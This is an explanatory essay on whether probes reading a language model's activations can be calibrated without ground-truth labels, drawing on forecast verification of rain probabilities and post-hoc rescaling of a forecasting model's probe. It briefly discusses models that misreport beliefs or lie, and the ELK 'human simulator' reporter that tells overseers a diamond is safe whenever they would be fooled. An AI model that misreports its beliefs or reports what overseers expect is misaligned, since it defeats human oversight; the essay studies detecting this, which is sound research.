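# Can a probe for a language model's beliefs be calibrated without ground truth?

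## What a belief probe reads, and what calibrating it could mean

A belief probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activity and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the model takes a statement to be true. Researchers build such probes because a model's words are an unreliable guide to the information inside it. The model may repeat a common error, agree with the user or play a role. Calibrating a probe means adjusting its numbers until they work as probabilities, so that 0.7 means a 70% probability. Researchers usually do this by comparing the numbers with known answers, but many of the statements people most want to use a probe on have no known answers. Where answers exist, they record what is true, which may differ from what the model believes.

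### From activations to a number

A language model breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each vector (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. The model uses the last token's vector at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, so that after "New Orleans is in" the token "Louisiana" gets a high one. These are only probabilities of what token comes next, and the model does not output a probability that New Orleans is in Louisiana. A probe is an attempt to find that probability in the model's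 activations.

To build a probe, a researcher collects statements with labels (true or false), runs each one through the model without changing the model's weights, and saves the vector h at some layer. Most researchers take the vector at the final token, since only that position has received information from the whole sentence. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

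z = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training changes only the weights w and the constant b. In logistic regression, the most common method, training finds the values that make the labels most probable. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, often called a "truth direction", and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies.

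A probe with thousands of adjustable weights might fit such a direction even if the model had not learned one. To check this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four types of probe on its activations for statements about animals. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. It was between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomised model, little better than chance, and 1.0 on the real one. So the probes were detecting something the model had learned in training. This result doesn't show whether they were detecting truth or a property that happens to accompany truth in a list of facts about animals.

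### Why 0.9 need not mean 90%

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, give the standard definition. Let Y be 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, and let f(X) be the classifier's output. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

If a classifier is calibrated, 70% of the statements it scores at 0.7 are true. If only 80% of the statements it scores at 0.9 are true, it is over-confident at that level, and its calibration error there is 0.1. Calibration is defined over groups of statements, so no single statement can show whether a classifier is calibrated. It also depends on which statements are included, so a probe may be calibrated on geography but badly calibrated on medicine.

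The logistic function does not guarantee this match. Multiplying every sum z in a probe by three keeps the ranking of the statements, and therefore the AUROC, the same, but changes an output of 0.88 to 0.998. Several popular probes leave this scale arbitrary. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that support vector machines and mean-difference classifiers output a distance from a boundary, and that passing this distance through a sigmoid (another name for the logistic function) puts it in the right range without making it a probability.

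Logistic regression has a better claim to calibration, because its training penalises bad probabilities as well as wrong answers. But Bai and colleagues proved that it is over-confident even when a logistic model generated the data and examples far outnumber features. The excess confidence grows roughly in proportion to d/n, the number of features divided by the number of examples. If there are fewer examples than features and some boundary separates the two classes completely, the weights grow without limit and nearly every output is close to 0 or 1. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights, which usually reduces the problem), so it does not give the error of any particular probe. Still, probes tend to have few examples per feature. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, while a well-known set of true and false statements, which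 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell assembled in 2023, has 6,084 entries.

The usual remedy is post-hoc rescaling, which fits a correction to the finished probe's outputs but also needs labels. Without labels, even an intermediate output is hard to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that 0.5 may mean the model is unsure, or that the probe cannot separate true from false in that part of the activation space.

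### Two targets

So far, "calibrated" has meant calibrated to the world, which is checked with truth labels. A probe meant to measure what the model believes should instead output the model's own degree of belief. Checking that requires belief labels, which are records, obtained without the probe, of how strongly the model believes each statement.

Suppose that a model is 0.9 sure of each of 1,000 statements, and that 700 of them are true. A probe that faithfully measures the model's confidence gives 0.9, while one calibrated to the world gives 0.7. Rescaling the faithful probe to give 0.7 makes it a better guide to whether the statements are true, but it no longer measures how sure the model is. A doctor using the model to judge whether a drug works needs 0.7, but an investigator who suspects the model of lying, or who wants to know why it recommended the drug, needs 0.9. In *When Agents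 Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish, for stated probabilities, between holding a miscalibrated belief in good faith and misreporting a belief.

Training a probe on truth labels moves its output towards how often the statements are true, even if the model's belief differs. In the example, a probe that faithfully reports the model's belief gives 0.9 throughout. Its Brier score (the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better) is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. A probe that gives 0.7 throughout scores better, at 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The loss in logistic regression is also lowest at 0.7.

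A worse difficulty is that truth labels alone can't separate the probe's errors from the model's. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 on statements of which 70% are true. The model may be overconfident and the probe faithful to its beliefs. Or the model may be 70% confident, as it should be, and the probe may be exaggerating, as Bai and colleagues' theorem would lead us to expect. The truth labels are the same in both cases. They could distinguish the two only if we already knew that the model's beliefs were calibrated, in which case the two targets would coincide. But whether those beliefs are calibrated is one of the things we would use a belief probe to find out.

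Belief labels are much harder to get than truth labels. Anyone with a map can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the sentence to show how little that label reveals about what the model believes. The name Bissau may never have appeared in the training data, and the model may have no belief about where the city is. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model's credence, or degree of belief, as a hidden quantity that nobody can read from the weights. It links credence to observable behaviour by assuming that it equals the probability with which the model generates an answer.

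von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, offer a more practical definition. They count as a model's "default belief" whatever it says consistently when it acts as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and they check this by sampling five answers to each question. That is a real belief label, though of a limited kind. It records a yes or a no, with no degree. And because the researchers wanted to study facts the model demonstrably knew, they discarded every question on which the default answer was wrong, so on their data belief labels and truth labels agree everywhere. Such a set can expose a bad lie detector, but it cannot show which of the two targets a good one is tracking.

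### Statements that nobody can check

The strongest reason for wanting a belief probe is that models may come to hold information that people lack. The Alignment Research Center named the problem of recovering this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Its report of that name (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions are too complicated for a person to follow, and a few of these would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the diamond still looks safe in the picture. To predict that picture correctly, the system must somehow have represented the swap or the tampering.

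Training a "reporter", a component that answers questions from the predictor's internal computation, on cases simple enough for people to label does not guarantee that it will answer honestly in hard cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training cannot distinguish. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers on the easy cases, so they have the same training loss. On the hard cases, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever a person would be fooled. If the human labels contain mistakes, the simulator has a lower training loss than the translator because it copies them.

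A belief probe is a simple reporter and has the same problem. If the translator and the simulator give the same probabilities on every checkable question, they are equally well calibrated on those questions. A good calibration score there is therefore weak evidence about the questions we can't check. We need some further reason to think that the probe works like the translator.

### Whether there is a belief to read

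A probe can be faithful to a model's degree of belief only if the model has one, and philosophers dispute whether models do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because models are trained from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs they have are about statistical relations between tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein think earlier arguments of this kind confuse a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text. This seems right, but it shows only that models could have belief-like states.

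Murray Shanahan holds a milder view than the sceptics who often cite his earlier remarks suggest. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024), he ties the word "belief" to creatures that act and adjust to what they find out. The word fits a bare next-token predictor badly, but fits better as a system gains vision, tools or a body.

Two positive accounts of belief require different evidence. Interpretationism, which *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies to language models, holds that a system has beliefs if assuming that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a version of this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, using 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. For the most capable models, a single number inferred for each case predicted held-out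 answers with high accuracy. Representationalism, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes it, has a stricter condition, that a belief needs an internal state that represents the proposition and plays the right causal role in the system. A probe needs a state to read, so it depends on something close to this condition. A sceptic can accept Smolin and Wilder's predictions and still deny that any one direction in the activations encodes the number.

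Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes avoiding part of the dispute by speaking of "generalized" attitudes, such as a system's models and probabilities, which do not require a mind. He also separates active beliefs, which in a neural network would be in the activations, from those stored in the weights. A probe reads active beliefs while the model processes a particular text, and the text can matter a great deal. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, used social pressure and general scepticism to talk models out of plain facts, and some ended up agreeing that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Their test covers only what models assert, not what happens inside them. Still, a claim about what a model believes needs to specify the context and, when the model is playing a character, whose belief is meant.

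### Four standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and each standard suggests its own test.

*Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on matters where the model should know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to explain its success. The test scores the beliefs against truth labels. But people can label only settled, unambiguous claims, and on those claims truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, the two philosophers took probes of Azaria and Mitchell's type, which were over 80% accurate on common facts, and added negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

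Bao and colleagues attribute that failure more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations across six topics. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the far more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar, but the trend is clear. Even so, probes may still track something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. Von Klinski and colleagues built three sets of questions in which truth conflicts with the likelihood of the wording, the belief of a character the model is playing, or obedience to an instruction. In the last set, the correct answer to a sum breaks a formatting rule and a wrong answer follows it. Each of the eight existing probes they tested failed on at least one set.

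*Coherence* requires the numbers to obey the laws of probability and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. We can test this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) found in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* that recent probes can come fairly close to coherence. However, properties other than belief can also be coherent. "Most Westerners believe this" may behave much like a truth value, which is one objection to probes trained on coherence alone. Checking negations also doesn't determine the scale of the sums, because if two opposite statements have sums of z and −z, their probabilities add up to 1 no matter what number z is multiplied by.

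*Uniformity* requires the same representation, decoded in the same way, to work across subjects. The natural test is to train a probe on sentences about cities and try it on sentences about plants or arithmetic. Meeting this standard would justify using a probe where nobody has labels. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the requirement is partly pragmatic, since a model might track truth in a different way for each subject, and a single probe would then be of little help. They cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that found different truth directions even for positive and negative sentences about cities.

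*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. A researcher can test this by intervening on the activations, for example by pushing those for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and checking whether the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain. This is the most direct of the four standards for distinguishing belief from truth, since a pattern of activations may carry perfect information about the world without affecting anything the model does. It is also the hardest to apply, because what a belief should do depends on the system's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but the same belief would lead them to say opposite things.

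None of these tests alone shows that 0.9 is the right number for a belief. In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest checking the numbers by including claims on which the model could not reasonably hold a firm opinion, like the one about the stars. A faithful probe should give such claims a number near 0.5, assuming the model is reasonable, but a probe that had learned nothing would do the same.

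## Rain forecasts: separating reliability from resolution

Calibration is easy to check for rain forecasts, because a forecaster states a probability and a rain gauge shows within a day whether it rained. Rain forecasts therefore show how much truth labels can establish when they are plentiful and prompt. Meteorologists use these labels to check two qualities, either of which a forecaster can have without the other. Reliability is their word for calibration, and resolution means that the forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones.

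### Splitting the Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed his score in a weather journal in 1950. For N forecasts f, with an outcome y of 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, the score is

B = (1/N) × the sum of (f − y)².

A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and lower scores are better. If someone thinks the chance of rain is q but states f, they should expect a score of q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (f − q)². This is lowest when f equals q, so forecasters have no reason to misstate their opinions. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

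But the score combines several things. A forecaster in a desert gets a low score with no effort because it almost never rains. The American meteorologist Allan Murphy used a short derivation to separate the components in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973).

First, sort the days by the forecast they received. Say the forecaster gave the value f_k on n_k days, and it rained on a fraction o_k of them. The average squared error in that group is

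(f_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k).

The first part is the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which remains even if the forecaster states the actual frequency.

The variance of all the outcomes together is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the fraction of all days on which it rained (the base rate). Like any variance, it equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them. So the average of o_k(1 − o_k) over all days equals ō(1 − ō) minus the average of (o_k − ō)².

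Putting this into the first expression, and weighting each group by its share of the days, gives

B = ō(1 − ō) + Σ(n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)² − Σ(n_k/N)(o_k − ō)²

or in words

score = variance of outcomes + reliability penalty − resolution.

The variance of outcomes depends on the weather and measures how hard the task is. The forecaster controls the other two terms, reliability and resolution. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets them by replacing each forecast with how often it rained after that forecast, so a 0.2 followed by rain a tenth of the time becomes 0.1. The reliability penalty is the amount by which this replacement improves the score. Resolution is the amount by which the new forecasts score better than forecasting the base rate every day. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this decomposition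 from the Brier score to every proper score.

The split is exact only if all the days in a group had the same forecast. American rain forecasts usually come in steps of 0.1, so this is easy to arrange. A probe's outputs can take any value between 0 and 1 and hardly ever repeat, so an analyst has to put neighbouring values into bins, and the three terms no longer add up to the score. Suppose a bin contains a forecast of 0.1, after which it stayed dry, and one of 0.3, after which it rained. Their average squared error is 0.25. The usual procedure treats both forecasts as 0.2, their average, and so splits a score of 0.34 instead. Siegert explains that the split is then correct for the averaged forecasts, but not for the ones the forecaster gave.

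Very narrow bins do not solve this. If each bin contains a single day, the frequency of rain in it is 0 or 1, and the resolution term equals the whole variance of the outcomes. Random numbers with enough decimal places would then appear to have perfect resolution. A milder form of this problem affects any finite sample. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the split computed from a sample overstates how good a score relabelling could achieve.

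### The American record

The US National Weather Service began attaching probabilities to its rain forecasts nationwide in 1965, after several years of trials. In *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) thought meteorology was still the only field that regularly issued probability forecasts to the public. The forecasters combined computer guidance with their own judgement, and after each forecast they learned whether it had rained.

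Getting that answer required a precise definition of rain, which was officially at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a point in the forecast area, in practice at the official gauge. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reported that many forecasters had other definitions in mind, based on a questionnaire given to almost 700 of them. A forecaster thinking of rain anywhere in the city will give a higher probability than one thinking of a single gauge. The first will look miscalibrated when checked against the gauge, even if their opinion about the weather is sound.

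An experiment in St. Louis showed how narrow the forecasters' skill with probabilities could be. Fourteen of them gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges, and also the chance of rain somewhere in the metropolitan area. The chance for the whole area can never be lower than the highest of the five gauge chances, and should usually be higher. On 685 of 770 occasions the forecasters repeated the highest gauge chance, and on 59 they went below it. Yet they gave matching numbers 93% of the time for two other quantities that must be equal, the average chance of rain across the area and the share of the area that would get wet.

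Forecasters did well on the probabilities they issued every day. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities. The temperature results are striking because the public forecasts did not attach probabilities to temperatures. In the Denver experiment that Murphy and Winkler had described in 1973, two forecasters gave ranges they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the day's high or the night's low. Of the 132 temperatures, 45% fell inside the 50% ranges and 73% inside the 75% ranges. The match is close, although the sample is small and comes from only two forecasters, both experienced.

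*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* examined a later set of National Weather Service forecasts and found them relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in resolution. It rained about as often as the forecasters' probabilities implied, but those probabilities could have distinguished better between wet days and dry ones.

### A forecast of 20% that meant 5%

The opposite fault appears in forecasts from The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compares 169,163 of the channel's forecasts with hourly gauge records. The company did not archive its forecasts, so the researchers copied them from its website every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They started with one city in each state, then dropped eight because the nearest weather station was too far away or its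 elevation was too different, leaving 42. Each forecast covered a 12-hour daytime period zero to nine days ahead.

Bickel and Kim plotted the results on a reliability diagram. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability and the vertical axis shows how often it rained, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. For same-day forecasts, the points from 0.4 to 0.9 lay close to the diagonal, but the point for 0.2 lay far below it. It rained after only 5.5% of the 4,930 forecasts of 0.2. If the true chance had been 0.2 each time and the days had been independent, the frequency would have fallen between about 18.5% and 21.5% in 99% of such samples. Neighbouring days and cities tend to have similar weather, so the real range is wider, but not nearly wide enough to include 5.5%.

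These forecasts made up 4,930 of the 17,338 same-day forecasts, or 28.4%, and the base rate of rain was 0.18. Murphy's split gives their contribution to the two terms:

reliability penalty: 0.284 × (0.20 − 0.055)² = 0.0060

resolution: 0.284 × (0.18 − 0.055)² = 0.0044

The penalty exceeds the resolution, so on these days the company's forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast of 0.18 would have. They were still informative, because rain was less than a third as likely as usual on days with a same-day forecast of 0.2. Someone who knew the record could have read "20%" as "5.5%", which would have removed the whole penalty and kept the resolution.

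Overall, the same-day forecasts were useful. Their Brier score, B, was 0.095, while always forecasting the base rate, ō, would have scored 0.148, which is the variance of the outcomes, ō(1 − ō). Meteorologists express the improvement as a skill score, 1 − B/[ō(1 − ō)], which here is 36%. Perfect forecasts have a skill score of 100%, forecasts no better than the base rate have a score of 0, and worse forecasts have a negative score. In Murphy's split, the skill score is the difference between resolution and the reliability penalty, divided by the variance of the outcomes.

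The gauge records could show that 0.2 was the wrong number, but not why the company gave it. Its forecasters may have thought there was a 20% chance of rain on days that were nearly always dry, or they may have known better and something distorted their opinion before it reached the website. Probes present the same difficulty, as described earlier, because truth labels cannot separate the probe's errors from the model's. Bickel and Kim made progress on it by asking Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at the company, how it produced the numbers.

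According to Rose, the forecasters edited the verbal description of the weather rather than the probabilities. When they changed "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for instance, a program made the smallest change to the underlying weather variables that would fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry. Bickel and Kim suggest that the program therefore treated all the dry probabilities as nearly equivalent, which would explain why the company gave a same-day forecast of 0.1 only half as often as 0.2. If so, much of the error came from the program that turned the forecasters' opinions into numbers. But this is an inference from how the software worked, and nobody had recorded what the forecasters privately thought.

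A different distortion affected the middle of the scale, where the company avoided 0.5. Among forecasts made eight days ahead, it gave 0.6 on 4,082 occasions and 0.5 on only 95. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, explain that the company did this deliberately because it believed users would take 0.5 as an admission of ignorance. In a country where it rains on about a fifth of days, a forecaster with no information about a particular day should give about 0.2. A forecast of 0.5 is a strong claim because it is more than twice that base rate.

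The long-range forecasts were also much worse than the short-range ones. Human forecasters rarely changed the computer's forecasts more than six days ahead, so those for days seven to nine were essentially computer output. At eight days the skill score was −12%. Distant weather is harder to predict, but a forecast of 0.6 should still mean a 60% chance of rain. A forecaster who knows less can remain calibrated by staying closer to the base rate. Nine days ahead, the frequency of rain after each forecast value ranged only from 12% to 32%, so calibrated forecasts would have stayed within that range. More than a third of the company's nine-day forecasts were 0.0 or 0.6.

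Calibration also varied with the season. Same-day forecasts were too high by 0.029 on average from October to March and by 0.086 from April to September, and the skill score fell from 44% to 23%. A single reliability diagram for the whole year averages over this difference, so correcting summer forecasts with the annual figures would still leave them miscalibrated.

### The Weather Channel against the National Weather Service

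Bickel and colleagues later repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, using almost 13 million forecasts for 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. They compared The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service, and also examined a smaller company, CustomWeather. The National Weather Service did better than The Weather Channel. From October to March, its skill scores for one, two and three days ahead were 47%, 41% and 33%, compared with 42%, 37% and 27% for The Weather Channel. The gap was smaller in the warm half of the year.

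Part of this gap could come from timing. In the western United States, the researchers collected the National Weather Service's forecasts up to three hours closer to the forecast period, which made its task easier. In the Northeast, both organisations forecast the same hours equally far in advance, and the National Weather Service still led by 50% to 44% for the next day in the cool season. The researchers concluded that The Weather Channel was not adding skill to the government's forecasts, although its daytime window probably suited many western users better.

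The National Weather Service, the better forecaster, was not perfectly calibrated either. In the warm season, only two of its next-day values, 0.1 and 0.9, passed the researchers' calibration test. Its forecasts were generally too low, partly because a stated 0.4 seemed to cover everything from 0.4 to 0.5. However, with around 250,000 forecasts for each season and distance, even small departures from the diagonal fail a statistical test. These departures also had little effect on the overall score. The resolution term was about ten times the reliability penalty, so a pass-or-fail calibration test would have missed nearly everything that made these forecasts good.

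CustomWeather's results show why the comparison needs skill scores. Its forecasts covered 24 hours, and rain is more common in 24 hours than in 12, which makes the outcomes more variable. For the next day in the cool season, its Brier score was worse than The Weather Channel's, 0.119 against 0.098, but its skill score, which adjusts for this variability, was better, 44% against 42%. Brier scores for two probes tested on different sets of statements need the same adjustment.

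The Weather Channel also had two next-day forecast values in the wrong order. It rained 84% of the time after a forecast of 0.7, more often than after 0.8. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not fix this, because it preserves the order of the values, but relabelling each value separately would. The forecast-verification researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. If a forecaster gives the same number on two days with very different chances of rain, relabelling that number cannot distinguish the days.

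### The base-rate forecaster

A forecaster who looked at the same-day records for those 42 cities could announce an 18% chance of rain for every city on every day. It rained on 18% of the days, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. All the forecasts fall into one group, whose frequency of rain equals the base rate, so the reliability penalty and the resolution are both zero. The Brier score is therefore the variance of the outcomes, 0.148, and the skill score is 0.

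The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts were much more useful, even though they were badly miscalibrated at the low end, so calibration cannot be the only aim for rain forecasts or belief probes. If exactly half the statements in a set are true, a probe that outputs 0.5 for all of them has an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency) of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Good calibration therefore means little without a measure, such as AUROC, of how well the probe separates true statements from false ones.

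A forecaster who knows nothing about today's weather is harder to detect if they know the base rate for each city. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one city and 30% in another, and the forecaster always gives each city its own base rate. With equal numbers of days from each, the combined base rate is 0.2 and the variance of outcomes is 0.16. The forecasts are again perfectly calibrated, but they also have a resolution of 0.01 and a skill score of 6%, all of which comes from the difference between the cities. Bickel and colleagues guarded against this by also analysing nine climate regions separately, in each half of the year. A probe's resolution can similarly be calculated within each subject. Otherwise, if the medical statements in a test set are mostly false and the geographical ones mostly true, a probe could score well just by distinguishing the two subjects.

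Siegert points out that a skill score compares forecasts with the base rate, which is a weak benchmark when the weather has an obvious pattern. For forecasts of European summer temperature, Siegert changed the benchmark from the long-run record to a simple prediction from the previous summer. The measured resolution fell by 45%, although the forecasts had not changed.

### Spread, the quantity that needs no outcomes

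The reliability penalty contains o_k, the frequency of rain after each forecast, so nobody can calculate it before the outcomes arrive. Resolution contains o_k too, along with the base rate ō. This is easy to overlook, because resolution sounds like a property of the forecasts alone. Without outcomes, an analyst can see only how much the forecasts differ from one another. The usual measure is their variance, or spread:

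spread = Σ(n_k/N)(f_k − f̄)²

where f̄ is the average forecast. The formula looks almost the same as the one for resolution, with forecasts in place of frequencies. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, each f_k equals o_k, the average forecast equals the base rate, and the two formulas give the same number. Bickel and colleagues use this to show that a perfectly calibrated forecaster's skill score is the spread divided by the variance of the outcomes.

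Without calibration, resolution and spread can differ by any amount. The numbers a forecaster gives to each group of days affect the spread but not the resolution, which depends on how the forecaster sorts the days into groups. For example, changing every 0.3 to 0.6 and every 0.1 to 0.0 increases the spread without changing the resolution. Multiplying the sums inside a probe by three, as in the earlier example, usually has the same effect.

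The rain records show how misleading spread can be. In this table, the fourth column gives the skill the forecasts would have had if calibrated, and the last column gives their actual skill.

| Forecasts | Spread | Variance of outcomes | Skill if calibrated | Actual skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, same day | 0.053 | 0.148 | 36% | 36% |
| The Weather Channel, 8 days ahead | 0.049 | 0.167 | 29% | −12% |
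| CustomWeather, 6 days ahead, cool season | 0.029 | 0.213 | 14% | 15% |
| CustomWeather, 7 days ahead, cool season | 0.067 | 0.213 | 31% | −10% |

The Weather Channel's same-day and eight-day forecasts had nearly the same spread, but the same-day forecasts were useful, while the eight-day forecasts were less accurate than always forecasting the base rate. Even the exact match in the first row is partly luck, because the forecasts of 0.2 alone added 0.006 to the reliability penalty. The resolution must therefore have been at least 0.059, somewhat more than the spread.

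CustomWeather's forecasts show even more clearly that spread alone can mislead. Between six and seven days ahead, their spread more than doubled while their skill became negative. An analyst who looked only at spread would have concluded that the company knew more about the weather seven days ahead than six. The head of CustomWeather explained to Bickel and colleagues that beyond six days the company had only coarse data without usable rain probabilities, and had been deriving probabilities from predicted amounts of rain.

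## A probe on a forecasting model: rescaling when answers arrive later

Researchers can check a language model that forecasts news events much as they would check a weather forecaster. The model gives an answer with a probability, and weeks or months later researchers learn whether the answer was right. They can then use these outcomes as truth labels for a probe on the model and for post-hoc rescaling.

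Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a forecasting model with about 8 billion weights. Each prompt contained a question, some background and usually five news articles. One question was which stadium would host the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge. The model wrote out its reasoning, then a short answer and its stated confidence, which is the probability it gave that the answer was right. A second language model compared each answer with the true one, so that "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" would count as the same.

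The main probe reads the activations at layer 21 of 36, over the prompt and the written reasoning. It summarises which activations tend to be large together across the text, rather than taking one token's vector, and then applies a linear step and the logistic function. The researchers trained it to predict whether the model's answer was right, using one attempt at each of about 52,000 questions. They tested it on 3,020 answers, ten for each of 302 other questions.

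### Equal ranking, unequal calibration

The probe and the stated confidence were equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. Their calibration differed. To measure it, Sarfati and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins by probability and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ(n_b/N) × |share of right answers in bin b − average probability in bin b|

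where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N the total. The probe's ECE was 0.044 and that of the stated confidence was 0.093. When the model stated 0.93, its answer was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 0.75, only 44% of the time. Below 0.5 its stated confidence was nearly calibrated. The prompt had explained a scoring rule based on the Brier score and told the model to maximise its score, so the overconfidence was not due to a rule that rewarded exaggeration.

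The probe's results are probably slightly inflated. The researchers tried three kinds of probe at every layer and at seven points in the text, and they cite results on the test questions to explain why they chose this one. When they repeated the experiment on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, they avoided this problem by choosing the probes on separate validation questions. The probe's ECE was 0.054 on GLM-4.7-Flash, compared with 0.287 for stated confidence, and 0.102 on GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 0.255. The calibration advantage therefore doesn't depend on using the test questions to select the probe.

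The probe's advantage may depend on the labels, however. The researchers trained the probe on thousands of answers labeled right or wrong, but used the model's stated confidence unadjusted. Since the two ranked the answers equally well, correcting the stated confidence using the same labels might have removed most of the difference.

### Four ways to rescale

Each method compares the finished probabilities with held-out labelled answers, then fits a function that converts each probability into a new one.

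*Platt scaling*, which John Platt introduced for support vector machines in 1999, has two parameters. It first converts a probability p into its log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)). For a probe, z is simply the sum inside the logistic function. It then computes

new p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))).

The slope a stretches or squeezes the scale, and b shifts every value up or down. Fitting picks the a and b that make the labels most probable. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that some kinds of classifier push probabilities away from 0 and 1 in an S-shaped pattern, and a function of this form can undo that distortion.

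*Temperature scaling* keeps the slope but drops the shift, dividing z by a number T, the temperature. If T = 2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75, because halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, which changes them from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. Similarly, 0.1 becomes 0.25, while 0.5 doesn't change. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling to be the simplest method for neural networks and often the most effective.

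The forecasting model is an example of the error that can result from leaving out the shift. The table gives the results of both methods at three levels of stated confidence. T is chosen to correct the first row, and a and b to correct the first two. The frequency in the last row is approximate, because Sarfati and colleagues report only that stated confidence was nearly calibrated in that range.

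| Stated confidence | Share right | Temperature scaling, T = 3.05 | Platt scaling, a = 0.73, b = −1.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | about 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Temperature scaling can't change 0.75 to 0.44, because dividing z by a positive number never moves a probability across 0.5. Platt scaling can, but here it makes the low values worse, and they needed no correction. A real fit would compromise between the three rows, because neither formula matches the pattern of the model's errors.

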